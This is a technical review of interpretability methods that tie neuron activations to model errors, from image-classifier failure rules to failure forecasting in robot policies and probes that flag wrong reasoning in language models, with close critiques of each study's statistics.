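Nobody has a complete list of the features that an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses, so these audits cannot measure the share of spurious features they miss. Salient ImageNet covers only the five most important of 2,048 neurons for each class, and Singla and Feizi warn that heatmaps may not reveal properties without a location in the picture, such as gender or race. Planting a bias gives an audit a known answer to check against, but the two biased classes in FairFaces are too few to estimate reliably how often audits miss a bias, and a planted bias may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The rate of false alarms is just as uncertain, because estimating it requires many classes known to be free of bias.

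Showing that a model relies on a feature also doesn't show that the feature explains the model's errors. In an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 photographs of oxen show a cart, a farmer or a palm tree, and that the classifier misses 45 of these, or 5%. If it also misses 5 of the other 100, the spurious features explain none of its errors. If it instead misses 40 of the other 100, the photographs without these features have an error rate of 40% and an error coverage of 47%, meaning that they account for 47% of all errors. Neurons for carts and palm trees could contribute to the class score in both cases, so only counting the errors would distinguish the two. Errors can be counted this way for Waterbirds because the dataset's makers controlled the backgrounds. The ordinary classifier was right on 97.3% of images on average but only 62.6% in its worst group, so the background is a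 source of errors in that dataset.

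## Rules that link neuron activations to correct and wrong predictions

Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" and found neurons that should not matter for it, but they did not count how many oxen the network missed because of those neurons. Other methods start from the network's mistakes and search for neurons whose activations are associated with wrong predictions.

### Failure rules in Barlow

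Singla and colleagues call their method Barlow, after the psychologist Horace Barlow. It analyses one ImageNet class at a time and can group the photographs by label or by prediction. For the class "purse", grouping by label takes every photograph labelled as a purse, so the failures are purses that the model classified as something else. Grouping by prediction takes every photograph that the model classified as a purse, so the failures are photographs of other things.

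Barlow keeps the 20 penultimate-layer neurons that are most informative about failure and fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions. At each step, Barlow picks the neuron and threshold that best separate failures from successes, and splits the images by whether that neuron's activation is above or below the threshold. The final groups are the leaves of the tree, and the path to each leaf is a rule. Singla and colleagues limit each path to three questions because people can keep only a few conditions in mind.

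A decision tree with a single question is enough to find a failure mode for purses. The question is about a neuron that seems to respond to buckles. The counts below are calculated from the paper's rates, assuming the class has exactly 1,300 photographs.

| "Buckle" activation | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3641 | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
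| 0.3641 or above | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 30.85% | 100% |

The model misses purses about twice as often when the buckle neuron is weak. But it still gets most of them right, so a tree used to predict failure would answer "correct" for both leaves and never catch an error. Judged as a predictor, the tree is useless. Singla and colleagues want it to describe where errors concentrate, so they score it by its average leaf error rate (ALER):

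$$\text{ALER} = \sum_{l} \text{ER}(C_l) \times \text{EC}(C_l)$$

where $\text{ER}$ and $\text{EC}$ are the error rate and error coverage of leaf $l$. For purses this is 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.2102 × 0.3591 = 0.3433. To see what the number means, pick one of the 401 errors at random and look up the error rate of its leaf. ALER is the average result. The paper has a slip here, stating that the leaf error rates sum to one. It is the coverages that do, since every error falls in exactly one leaf. Because the coverages sum to one, ALER is a true weighted average, and at least one leaf must have an error rate as high as ALER.

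The gain over the base error rate is only 3.5 percentage points, although one leaf is 11 points above the base. The gain equals the variance of the leaf error rate across the images divided by the base error rate, so it can never be negative, and even a random split gains a little. But the gap between the purse rule's two leaf error rates, 41.8% and 21.0%, is too large to be explained by luck. It is about eight standard errors for groups of this size, far more than expected from the best of 2,048 unrelated neurons.

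Some of the other rules that Singla and colleagues display are much sharper:

| Class | Feature that is weak | Base error rate | Error rate in the leaf | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% |
| Hog | pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Tiger cat | close-up of a face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
| Monastery | greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% |

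Greenery is a spurious feature for recognizing a monastery, because monasteries can also stand in deserts. Stitching is part of a baseball, and Singla and colleagues call such a feature overemphasized if the model relies on it so heavily that the model fails when the feature is hidden. A person has to decide whether a feature is spurious or overemphasized. The remedy for the monastery is more varied backgrounds, and the remedy for the baseball is training images with the stitching covered.

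To find out how common such rules are, they looked at the most important leaf for each of the 1,000 classes, the one with the highest product of error rate and coverage. They called it valid if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the base error rate and it covered more than 20% of the errors.

| Model inspected | Questions in a row | Classes with a valid rule, by label | Classes with a valid rule, by prediction |
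|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1 | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | up to 3 | 90.0% | 64.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1 | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | up to 3 | 89.9% | 80.4% |

The purses that a model misses are easier to describe than the things it mistakes for purses, probably because the missed items all belong to one class, while the false alarms could be any kind of object.

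These percentages describe the network's training photographs, which Singla and colleagues also used to fit the trees. They chose this set because it has about 1,300 images per class, while the validation set has only 50. But the errors that remain on these images are the ones that training did not correct, and the network's errors on new photographs may follow a different pattern. Anyone who wants to use the purse rule should first check it on new photographs of purses.

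### Features from a second model

The purse problem occurs in an ordinary ResNet-50, but the buckle neuron belongs to a second, robust ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues use as a source of features. Changing a photograph to activate one of the robust network's neurons more strongly produces recognisable shapes, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces mostly noise.

The robust network tags the photographs, as a person might, with labels such as "buckle" and "greenery", and the tree relates these tags to another model's errors. The rule shows that the ordinary network does worse on photographs with a weak buckle tag, but not that it has a buckle neuron or responds to buckles at all.

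A failure rule depends on both the model that makes the errors and the model whose neurons are used to describe them. The neurons keep their tags when the inspected model changes, but the rules change. When Singla and colleagues analysed the robust network's own errors, the best rule for purses used a neuron they named "strings". The robust network missed 73% of purses overall and 93% of those that activated this neuron weakly. For tiger cats, the rule changed from one about close-up faces to one about green backgrounds.

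Borrowing features requires only the inspected model's predictions, so an engineer could analyse a commercial classifier without access to its hidden layers. However, some errors may be impossible to describe with the borrowed features. Valid rules were more common for the robust network, whose errors Barlow describes using that network's own features. Its trees also had a larger gain in ALER when the two networks had similar base error rates. These results fit the idea that a model's own features explain its errors better than borrowed ones, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

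Because the features are borrowed, researchers also can't test the role of buckles by intervening on the neuron itself. They can only change the photographs, for instance by covering the buckles. Singla and Feizi later did this for other features, using noise.

### Rules with proofs in Prophecy

Prophecy finds rules in the inspected model's own neurons, and it can sometimes prove them. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the approach, and *Prophecy* describes the finished tool. A rule has the form

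$$\forall x:\ \sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

Here $F_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $\sigma$ is a set of conditions on some of them, and $P$ is a property of the network's output $F(x)$, such as "the answer is class 1". The rule means that whenever the activations meet the conditions in $\sigma$, the output has property $P$.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its first hidden layer has two neurons, $a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. Its second has $c = \text{ReLU}(0.5a - 0.2b)$ and $d = \text{ReLU}(-0.5a + 0.1b)$. The score for class 1 is $c - d$ and the score for class 2 is $d - c$. They run five inputs through it and note which neurons are on, meaning above zero:

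| Input | Neuron $a$ | Neuron $b$ | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

In a decision tree fitted to this table, every example with $a$ on and $b$ off is class 1. When both are on, the answers are mixed, so Prophecy discards that path. Five examples are weak evidence that the class 1 rule holds for every possible input, but we can prove that it does. When $a$ is on and $b$ is off, $a$ is positive and $b = 0$, so $c = 0.5a$ is positive and $d = 0$. Class 1 therefore has the higher score.

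In larger networks, a program called a solver tries to prove a rule by searching for a counterexample, an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different answer. The rule holds if the solver can show that no counterexample exists. This is slow, so Prophecy proves a rule only for a limited region around the training inputs that satisfy it. If the proof fails or takes too long, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, if necessary down to a single input, where the proof is trivial. A successful proof may therefore cover far fewer inputs than the rule appears to cover.

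One network that Gopinath and colleagues studied gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. They found a pattern in its fifth hidden layer that held for 109,417 of 384,221 inputs and led to the advice "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. In one proof that used the pattern, they had to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons before the solver succeeded. The result is a guarantee, but 48 conditions are too many for a short summary. The method did produce some readable statements, such as that for one combination of distance and angles, the advice did not depend on either aircraft's speed. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them.

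A solver can prove what a network will output, but not that the output is correct, because correctness depends on facts outside the network. *Prophecy* gives the example of a model that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing. Proving that its predictions are accurate would require the true noise level for every possible input in the region, which nobody has, so the tool instead proves that the outputs stay within a plausible range. Rules that link activations to correct or wrong predictions therefore still have to be tested on examples with known answers.

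### Why errors are harder to summarise

*Prophecy* reports such tests for a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. Precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that have the predicted outcome, and recall is the share of images with that outcome that satisfy the rule. For a rule about errors, precision is the error rate and recall is the error coverage.

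| Rule | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is a 5 and the network recognises it | 100% | 81% | 100% | 78% |
| The network is wrong | 100% | 50% | 80% | 30% |

The rules always have 100% precision on the training data because the tool keeps only paths without exceptions. On new images, the rule for the digit 5 still holds almost perfectly, while the rule for errors loses precision and misses 70% of them.

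The first rule's success is less impressive than it looks, because its twelve conditions apply to a layer of ten neurons that appear to be the network's output scores for the ten digits. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and all the others, apart from neuron 9, to be below about 1,800. That comes close to restating that the network answers "5" because 5 has the highest score. The error rule uses seven conditions on a hidden layer of 32 neurons, so the comparison is unequal. The error rule is also better than its low recall suggests, because 80% of the answers it flags are wrong and errors are rare on MNIST. However, the test figures may rest on few images. They would fit a rule that flagged 15 images and caught 12 of 40 errors.

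Part of the difficulty is that a good model makes few errors to learn from. The training figures imply that Prophecy had about 5,400 correctly recognised 5s but only about 107 mistakes of every kind. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), including two of Prophecy's developers, used Prophecy to flag wrong answers from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They flagged answers by taking a majority vote of the rules from different layers. At first the rules caught only 4.9% of the errors, and 33% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. The network was so accurate on its training images that the tree had very few failures to learn from. When the researchers balanced the training data between right and wrong answers, the rules caught 74% of the errors, and 51.5% of the flagged answers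 were wrong. The comparison is not exact because the two runs contain slightly different numbers of errors (1,860 and 2,043 out of 10,000), but that discrepancy is much too small to explain the improvement.

Errors also have little in common, an obstacle that balancing does not remove. Gopinath and colleagues describe misclassified inputs as rare and spread across the input space. Training teaches a network to treat all 5s alike, so their activations end up close together, but it does not teach the network to group a 1 that looks like a 2 with a 9 that looks like a 4. In the later layers, an image misclassified as a 2 probably has much the same activations as a real 2, which is why the network gives that answer. Barlow handles this by looking at one class at a time and accepting a leaf in which most answers are right. Prophecy requires a leaf without exceptions, so when errors are few and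 scattered, it may find conditions that fit only those images.

An experiment with CLIP shows what happens in an extreme case. *Prophecy* applied the method to 497 photographs of cars and trucks, of which CLIP had classified 97 wrongly. The layer had 263,168 activations per photograph, and about 350 photographs served for training. The resulting rules were perfect on those. The reported test figures imply that the other 149 photographs included 100 correct and 49 wrong answers:

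| Rule | Photographs that satisfy it | With the predicted outcome | Share of all test photographs with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 103 | 69 (67%) | 67% |
| CLIP is wrong | 11 | 4 (36%) | 33% |

The rules did about as well as picking photographs at random would have. With hundreds of thousands of columns and a few hundred rows, some combination of activations will separate correct predictions from wrong ones by chance. *Prophecy* says the rules show potential to capture the logic behind CLIP's behaviour, but the test results don't support that claim.

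### Suspicious neurons in DeepFault

Software engineers have long looked for the faulty line in a program by running many tests, noting which lines each test executes, and suspecting the lines that run often in failed tests and seldom in successful ones. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies this method to neurons. It treats a neuron as active when its activation is above a threshold, and counts how often the neuron was active when the network was wrong ($af$), active when the network was right ($as$), inactive when the network was wrong ($nf$) and inactive when the network was right ($ns$).

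They try three formulas for turning the counts into a suspiciousness score. One of them, Ochiai, is

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{af}{\sqrt{(af + nf)(af + as)}}$$

For the inputs on which the neuron is active, $af/(af+nf)$ is the error coverage and $af/(af+as)$ is the error rate. Ochiai is the square root of their product. Barlow ranks its leaves by the product itself, so the two methods would rank groups of inputs in the same order.

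Tarantula, another of the formulas, compares how often the neuron is active on wrong and on right answers. It divides the first share by the sum of the two, so 0.5 means no difference. In an invented test with 1,000 images and 100 errors, three neurons might score as follows:

| Neuron | Active, wrong | Active, right | Inactive, wrong | Inactive, right | Error rate when active | Ochiai | Tarantula |
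|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 150 | 50 | 750 | 25% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| B | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 90 | 890 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Neuron B is always active, so its activity doesn't help predict errors, yet Ochiai ranks it above C, whose activity coincides with a fivefold increase in the error rate. Tarantula ranks C first, although C is active in only a tenth of the errors. The choice of formula therefore determines whether a summary gives priority to common problems or severe ones. All three formulas identify only neurons that are active during errors, so none would flag the missing buckle.

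To check the scores, Eniser and colleagues took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them slightly to activate the most suspicious neurons more strongly. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons. When they targeted ten neurons in one of the MNIST networks, accuracy on the altered images fell to between 20% and 23% for the suspicious neurons and to 75% for the random ones. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, it fell to 20% with Tarantula, 16% with Ochiai and 79% with random neurons, but only to 90% with D\*, the third formula. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, D\* did not differ significantly from random choice.

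The experiment by Eniser and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the suspicious neurons have badly trained weights. They computed the scores separately for each class, so a neuron that is active when the network misclassifies a 3 and inactive when it recognises one may just be a good detector for 8s. Altering a picture of a 3 to activate that neuron would push the answer towards "8" even in a well-trained network. Random neurons are too easy a comparison, because few of them favour one particular wrong answer. A fairer comparison would use neurons that are known to support another class and have no special connection with errors.

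### The smallest correction in NeuroInspect

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, approach a mistake by asking how the penultimate activations would have to change for the network to get it right. Such an account is called counterfactual, because it describes what would have happened under different conditions. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the method looks for a list of changes $\omega$, one per neuron, that minimises

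$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(h_t(h_b(x) + \omega),\, y\big) + \lambda_1 |\omega|_1 + \lambda_2 |\omega|_2$$

Here $h_b(x)$ is the list of penultimate activations and $h_t$ is the final layer, which turns them into class scores. The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The other two terms penalise large changes and changes to many neurons. A positive entry in $\omega$ marks a feature as insufficient, and a negative entry marks it as excessive.

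To go from explaining one prediction to summarizing a class's mistakes, Ju and colleagues take the five top-ranked neurons for each mistake and count how often each neuron appears. They then generate a picture of what the most frequent neurons respond to within that class, and a person decides which of these features the class should not depend on. In a network that identifies flowers, one such neuron responded to watermarks in the photographs of sweet peas.

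Unlike Barlow, the method works with the inspected network's own neurons, and the calculation shows that changing them would change its answer. But some change of this kind can correct almost any mistake, so finding one does not show what went wrong. The calculated effect of changing a neuron also depends only on its weights, not on how active it was. Suppose the network takes a cat for a dog, and the dog's score is 0.6 higher. A "whiskers" neuron has a weight of 1.0 for cat and 0.2 for dog, so raising its activation by 1 shifts the difference by 0.8 in favour of cat. A "lead" neuron has a weight of −0.3 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so lowering its activation by 1 shifts the difference by 0.7 in the same direction. The search will favour the same neurons whenever the network mistakes a cat for a dog, whether or not there was a lead in the picture. It can even mark the lead neuron as excessive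 when its activation was already zero. The ranking therefore describes the final layer's weights for a given confusion at least as much as it describes the misclassified images.

Ju and colleagues found stronger evidence when they retrained the final layer with a penalty that reduces the chosen neurons' influence on the affected class. In five experiments, they had planted the cause of the errors, for example by training a network on pictures in which every dog appeared with a chair. This retraining raised accuracy on animals without the planted object in all five, by 2.7 to 23.3 percentage points. A simpler penalty on the same neurons lowered accuracy in three of the five.

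On Waterbirds, they chose six neurons for water and forest after looking at pictures for 30 of the 2,048 neurons. Removing the six raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.0% to 68.4% and lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 91.4%. A rival method, DISC, reached 83.6% in the worst group, though it needs a separate collection of example concepts. The six neurons evidently account for only a small part of the network's reliance on the background. Removing neurons from the melanoma classifier had a similarly small effect on its sensitivity to artefacts.

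In the flower network, accuracy on the worst class rose from 33.3% to 58.3%, which could mean a change from only 4 to 7 correct answers out of 12. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing the right neurons and how much came from retraining.

### What an association can establish

A rule fitted to right and wrong answers can show that errors are more common in one group of inputs than in another. If the gap is much larger than chance would produce and appears again on new inputs, it is a real difference in the model's performance, and an engineer can use it without knowing its cause. For example, the engineer can send purse images with a weak buckle activation to a human checker, or report that the average accuracy hides a group with twice the error rate of the rest.

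It is not enough to decide how to fix the model. Suppose, in an invented version of the purse example, that the network has trouble with purses that someone is carrying. It misses 60% of those and 10% of purses photographed on their own. Buckles make no difference, but they are easier to see on a purse photographed on its own.

| | "Buckle" weak | "Buckle" strong |
|---|---|---|
| Purse carried by a person | 235 of 391 wrong (60%) | 91 of 151 wrong (60%) |
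| Purse on its own | 22 of 224 wrong (10%) | 53 of 534 wrong (10%) |
| All | 257 of 615 wrong (42%) | 144 of 685 wrong (21%) |

The bottom row is identical to Barlow's result. An engineer who read it as a problem with buckles might add hundreds of product photographs of purses without buckles, and the error rate would barely fall. The rule would also stop predicting errors on a shopping site where every purse appears on its own, because the error rate there would be 10% with or without a buckle.

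Splitting the photographs by a suspected third factor, as in this table, exposes the problem only if someone has thought of that factor and labelled it. Singla and colleagues name causal studies as the next step. For the purse, researchers would cover the buckle in photographs that the network classifies correctly, count how many it then gets wrong, and compare that with the count when a patch of the same size covers another part of the purse. If the rule concerns the model's own neurons, researchers can also change the activations directly, as some have done with neurons linked to false statements by language models.

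## Predicting success and failure in robots and language models from internal activations

A pattern fitted to past errors may fail on new ones, as the rules that *Prophecy* extracted from CLIP did. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore fit a predictor on some of a model's runs and test it on others. Robots suit this test because one run lasts hundreds of steps, and a warning halfway through might still prevent the failure.

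### Forecasting a robot's failures

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. They ran it in simulation on ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, with 50 runs per task. Of the 500 runs, 51.6% succeeded. The others reached the 520-step limit before finishing the task.

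The researchers averaged the layer 0 activations over the image tokens and used them to train a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 64 of them active at once. At each time step, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, used the average of the last 40 steps to estimate how likely the run was to fail. They kept 95 runs for testing, 51 failures and 44 successes. They had trained the sparse autoencoder on activations from all 500 runs, including the test runs, but not on the runs' outcomes.

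On the test runs, the AUROC was 0.81 with the features and 0.80 with the raw activations, so the sparse autoencoder kept nearly all the information about the outcome. But some of these predictions come too late for anyone to save the run. Successful runs finish early, so a run that is still going near the end will almost certainly fail.

Rogers and colleagues therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed run. They restored saved states of the simulator, let OpenVLA continue four times from each with some randomness in its choices, and counted the successes. The point of no return is the earliest state they checked from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%, which with four continuations means that none succeeded. Before this point, the AUROC was 0.71 with the features (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 with the raw activations (0.57 to 0.74). The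 intervals overlap widely and the comparison includes only 25 failures, so the features may not be better.

The number of useful warnings depends on how high the estimated probability of failure must be to raise an alarm:

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
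| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the middle threshold, 100 runs like these would produce about 26 useful warnings and 13 false alarms. If the robot succeeded 90% of the time, the same rates would give five or six useful warnings and more than 20 false alarms. The point of no return is only a rough estimate. One success in four continuations is compatible with a true chance of success from 5% to 70%. In one run, the added randomness also sometimes freed the arm from a position where OpenVLA normally stayed stuck.

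A more serious problem is that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of the runs with two moka pots and 80% of the runs where it had to put a book in a caddy. Rogers and colleagues compare their predictor with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome at that time step, regardless of the task. Using their success rates to rank all 500 runs only by the failure rate of each run's task gives a stronger baseline, with an AUROC of 0.70.

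That is almost the same as the 0.71 before the point of no return and slightly better than the predictor's 0.68 in the first 80 steps, although the sets of runs are not identical. The camera images make the task easy to recognise, so the predictor's early forecasts could rely largely on recognising hard tasks. The overall AUROC of 0.81 doesn't rule this out, because it pools early and late steps, and elapsed time alone predicts failure once the successful runs begin to finish. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task at the same time step would show whether the predictor detects more than task difficulty and elapsed time.

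### Describing the patterns behind the forecast

To find which features are associated with failure, Rogers and colleagues score each run on each feature by the highest value the feature's 40-step average reaches. For each feature, they then calculate the success rate of the 30 highest-scoring runs. For feature 480, the 30 runs came from four different tasks, and 29 failed. For feature 1578, 28 of the 30 succeeded.

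The next step is to find the moment when the feature becomes active. For each time step $t$, the method compares the feature's smoothed activation $\tilde a$ just after and just before:

$$c_t = \text{median}(\tilde a_{t:t+15}) - \text{median}(\tilde a_{t-15:t})$$

A brief spike hardly changes a median, so $c_t$ is large only where the activation rises and stays high. The method keeps the most prominent rise in each run, without using the run's outcome. A vision-language model then receives the three strongest clips for one task and a successful run, and describes what happens when the feature rises.

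To test a description, a second model reads it without seeing the feature's activations and judges how well it fits clips that played no part in writing it. The AUROC measures how well these judgements pick out the clips in which the feature is strongly active. Over 12 pairs of a feature and a task, the average was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the judge received a description of another feature. A few of the results show how uneven the descriptions are:

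| Feature | Task | Description (shortened) | AUROC | AUROC with another feature's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | stove and moka pot | arm moves toward the pot without holding it | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 480 | two moka pots | stalled or pushing attempt to grasp the pot | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 467 | two moka pots | gripper hovers near the pot's handle | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 850 | two moka pots | open gripper approaches the middle pot | 0.42 | 0.95 |
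| 1671 | two cans | arm carries a can to the basket | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 132 | book | arm puts the book in the caddy and lets go | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The description of feature 850 did worse than guessing, and a description written for another feature fit its clips much better. The description of feature 132 is accurate, but descriptions of other features fit almost as well because they also mention carrying the book. Each pair has only about 24 clips, so any single AUROC could be off by about 0.2. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat individual descriptions as hypotheses. The average gain over the swapped descriptions is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.35 after accounting for the choice of pairs.

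The researchers watched the runs and saw that feature 480 was strongly active while the arm stayed almost still near its target. In the moka-pot runs, the arm was touching the middle pot but did not get it onto the stove. In a microwave task, the same feature was active while the arm held or touched a mug near the open door, so its meaning depends partly on the task.

### Failure features or hard-task features?

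A feature that only recognises a hard task will look like a failure feature, because most runs of that task fail. The remedy is to compare the top 30 runs with the normal success rate of the tasks they come from:

| Feature | Source of its top 30 runs | Successes among the 30 | Successes expected from the task rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850, 35 and 467 | two moka pots | 1 for each feature | 3.6 |
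| 748 and 132 | book | 27 for each feature | 24 |
| 1671 | two tasks of putting groceries in a basket | 26 | 16 or 17 |

This makes features 850, 35 and 467 look far less remarkable. Thirty runs picked at random from the 50 moka-pot runs would include at most one success about 3% of the time. If 100 of the 2,048 features only recognised the moka-pot scene, about three would get this result by chance. Similarly, a random choice would do as well as the two book features about 4% of the time.

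Feature 1671 passes the test, because a random sample from its two tasks would contain 26 or more successes only about once in 50,000 tries, which is unlikely even for the best of 2,048 features. But the feature is active while the arm is putting a can in the basket, by which point the robot has already done much of the task, so the association, though real, explains very little.

Feature 480 is harder to judge because the expected number of failures depends on the mix of tasks in its 30 runs. If 27 were moka-pot runs and the other three came from tasks of average difficulty, the task failure rates alone would predict about 25 failures. If the runs were split evenly over the four tasks, the rates would predict 17 or 18. The actual number was 29, so the feature is between slightly and strongly informative, depending on the mix. Feature 685, with 28 failures spread over five tasks, is worth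 examining in the same way, but it was not one of the features with descriptions.

The ranking also favours failures because failed runs last longer. Every failed run lasts 520 steps, while successful runs stop early, so a feature has more time to reach a high peak in a failed run. Comparing peaks over the same number of steps would remove this advantage. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the features are better read as markers of the outcome than as its causes.

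### New tasks and better-tested names

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a much higher AUROC for OpenVLA, but under easier conditions. Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a probe identified the last 15 steps before the failure with an AUROC of 0.972. However, the runs used to fit and test the probe had tasks, starting positions and random seed in common, and they warn that the figure does not measure prediction on independent runs. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

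The same probe raised 3.32 warnings per run on ordinary images. AUROC compares one step with another, but a run contains hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate per step leads to several false alarms.

*SAFE* (2025) offers the best check on whether a detector has only learned which tasks are difficult. It trained a small network on OpenVLA's activations from seven of the ten tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this with three random splits. The AUROC was about 0.73 on both familiar and new tasks. The detector could not have learned the failure rates of the new tasks, although it might still recognise general signs of difficulty. The best of the other methods, which measured how close the activations were to those of earlier runs, reached 0.69 on new tasks. *SAFE* produces a single score, so its warnings don't show what is going wrong.

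MIND, a system from November 2026, connects the failure warning to named features. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) began with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A sparse autoencoder feature is named after a concept only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active, and the feature is active in a large enough share of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on new runs.

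The researchers also held one feature at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from between 0% and 25% to at least 92%. Random features of equal magnitude did not steer the arm. This is stronger evidence that a feature is named correctly than a match between its description and a video clip.

MIND's alarm is a weighted sum of measurements $z_j$, which record how long and how steadily each named feature has been active. The change in the alarm score $s$ from its baseline therefore splits exactly into one part per measurement:

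$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar z_j)$$

If the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close.

On the robot policy π0.5, the named features detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and gave half as many false alarms, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.71 for OpenVLA, because MIND learns to recognise failures from the moment they begin, for example when the robot drops the object, instead of forecasting them while the robot can still recover. The interventions show that a feature can move the arm, but not that it caused a particular failure.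 Testing that would require correcting the feature during a run that is going wrong and seeing whether the robot then succeeds.

### Wrong answers in language models

A language model that writes out its reasoning can also pass a point of no return. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, defined it much as Rogers and colleagues did for the robot. They took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems, restarted the model from many points in each, and measured how often it reached the correct answer. If $V_t$ is the share of correct continuations from step $t$, the best chance still to come is

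$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

A solution becomes unrecoverable at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Some problems are unrecoverable from the start, which suggests they are too hard for the model. In other cases, a single step ruins the solution. The rest are near misses, in which the model could still have succeeded at every point checked.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden activations of two Qwen3 models to predict whether the final answer was correct. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven properties of the written text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage over this classifier was less than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for counting the probe as using information from the activations.

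The probe was also much worse at catching some failures than others. These are the shares of wrong answers that it rated as more likely right than wrong:

| Kind of failure | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

Miss rates this high can occur with an AUROC of 0.81 because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the answers, not on the cut-off. On the larger model, this probe rated ruined solutions as sounder than near misses, but a second probe on the same layers, trained differently, ranked the two in the opposite order. The order therefore depends on how researchers train the probe as well as on the activations.

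Finding the step that ruined the solution was harder still. These steps tend to come late, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. In the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of cases and the probe in 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes did slightly better than the rule under one of two training settings. A monitor may therefore be able to detect that an answer is probably wrong without being able to locate the mistake. The labels may partly explain the probes' weak results, since each estimate of $V_t$ comes from only 4 to 16 continuations.

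An earlier study found a much larger advantage for activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words in that step. However, word counts from a single step are a weak baseline. The gap was much smaller in the Qwen3 study, which compared complete solutions, so the choice of text baseline can matter a great deal.

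Yuan and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty, as the OpenVLA study should have, by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions, and the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. The score therefore reflected more than problem difficulty. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was small, at 0.50 against 0.45.

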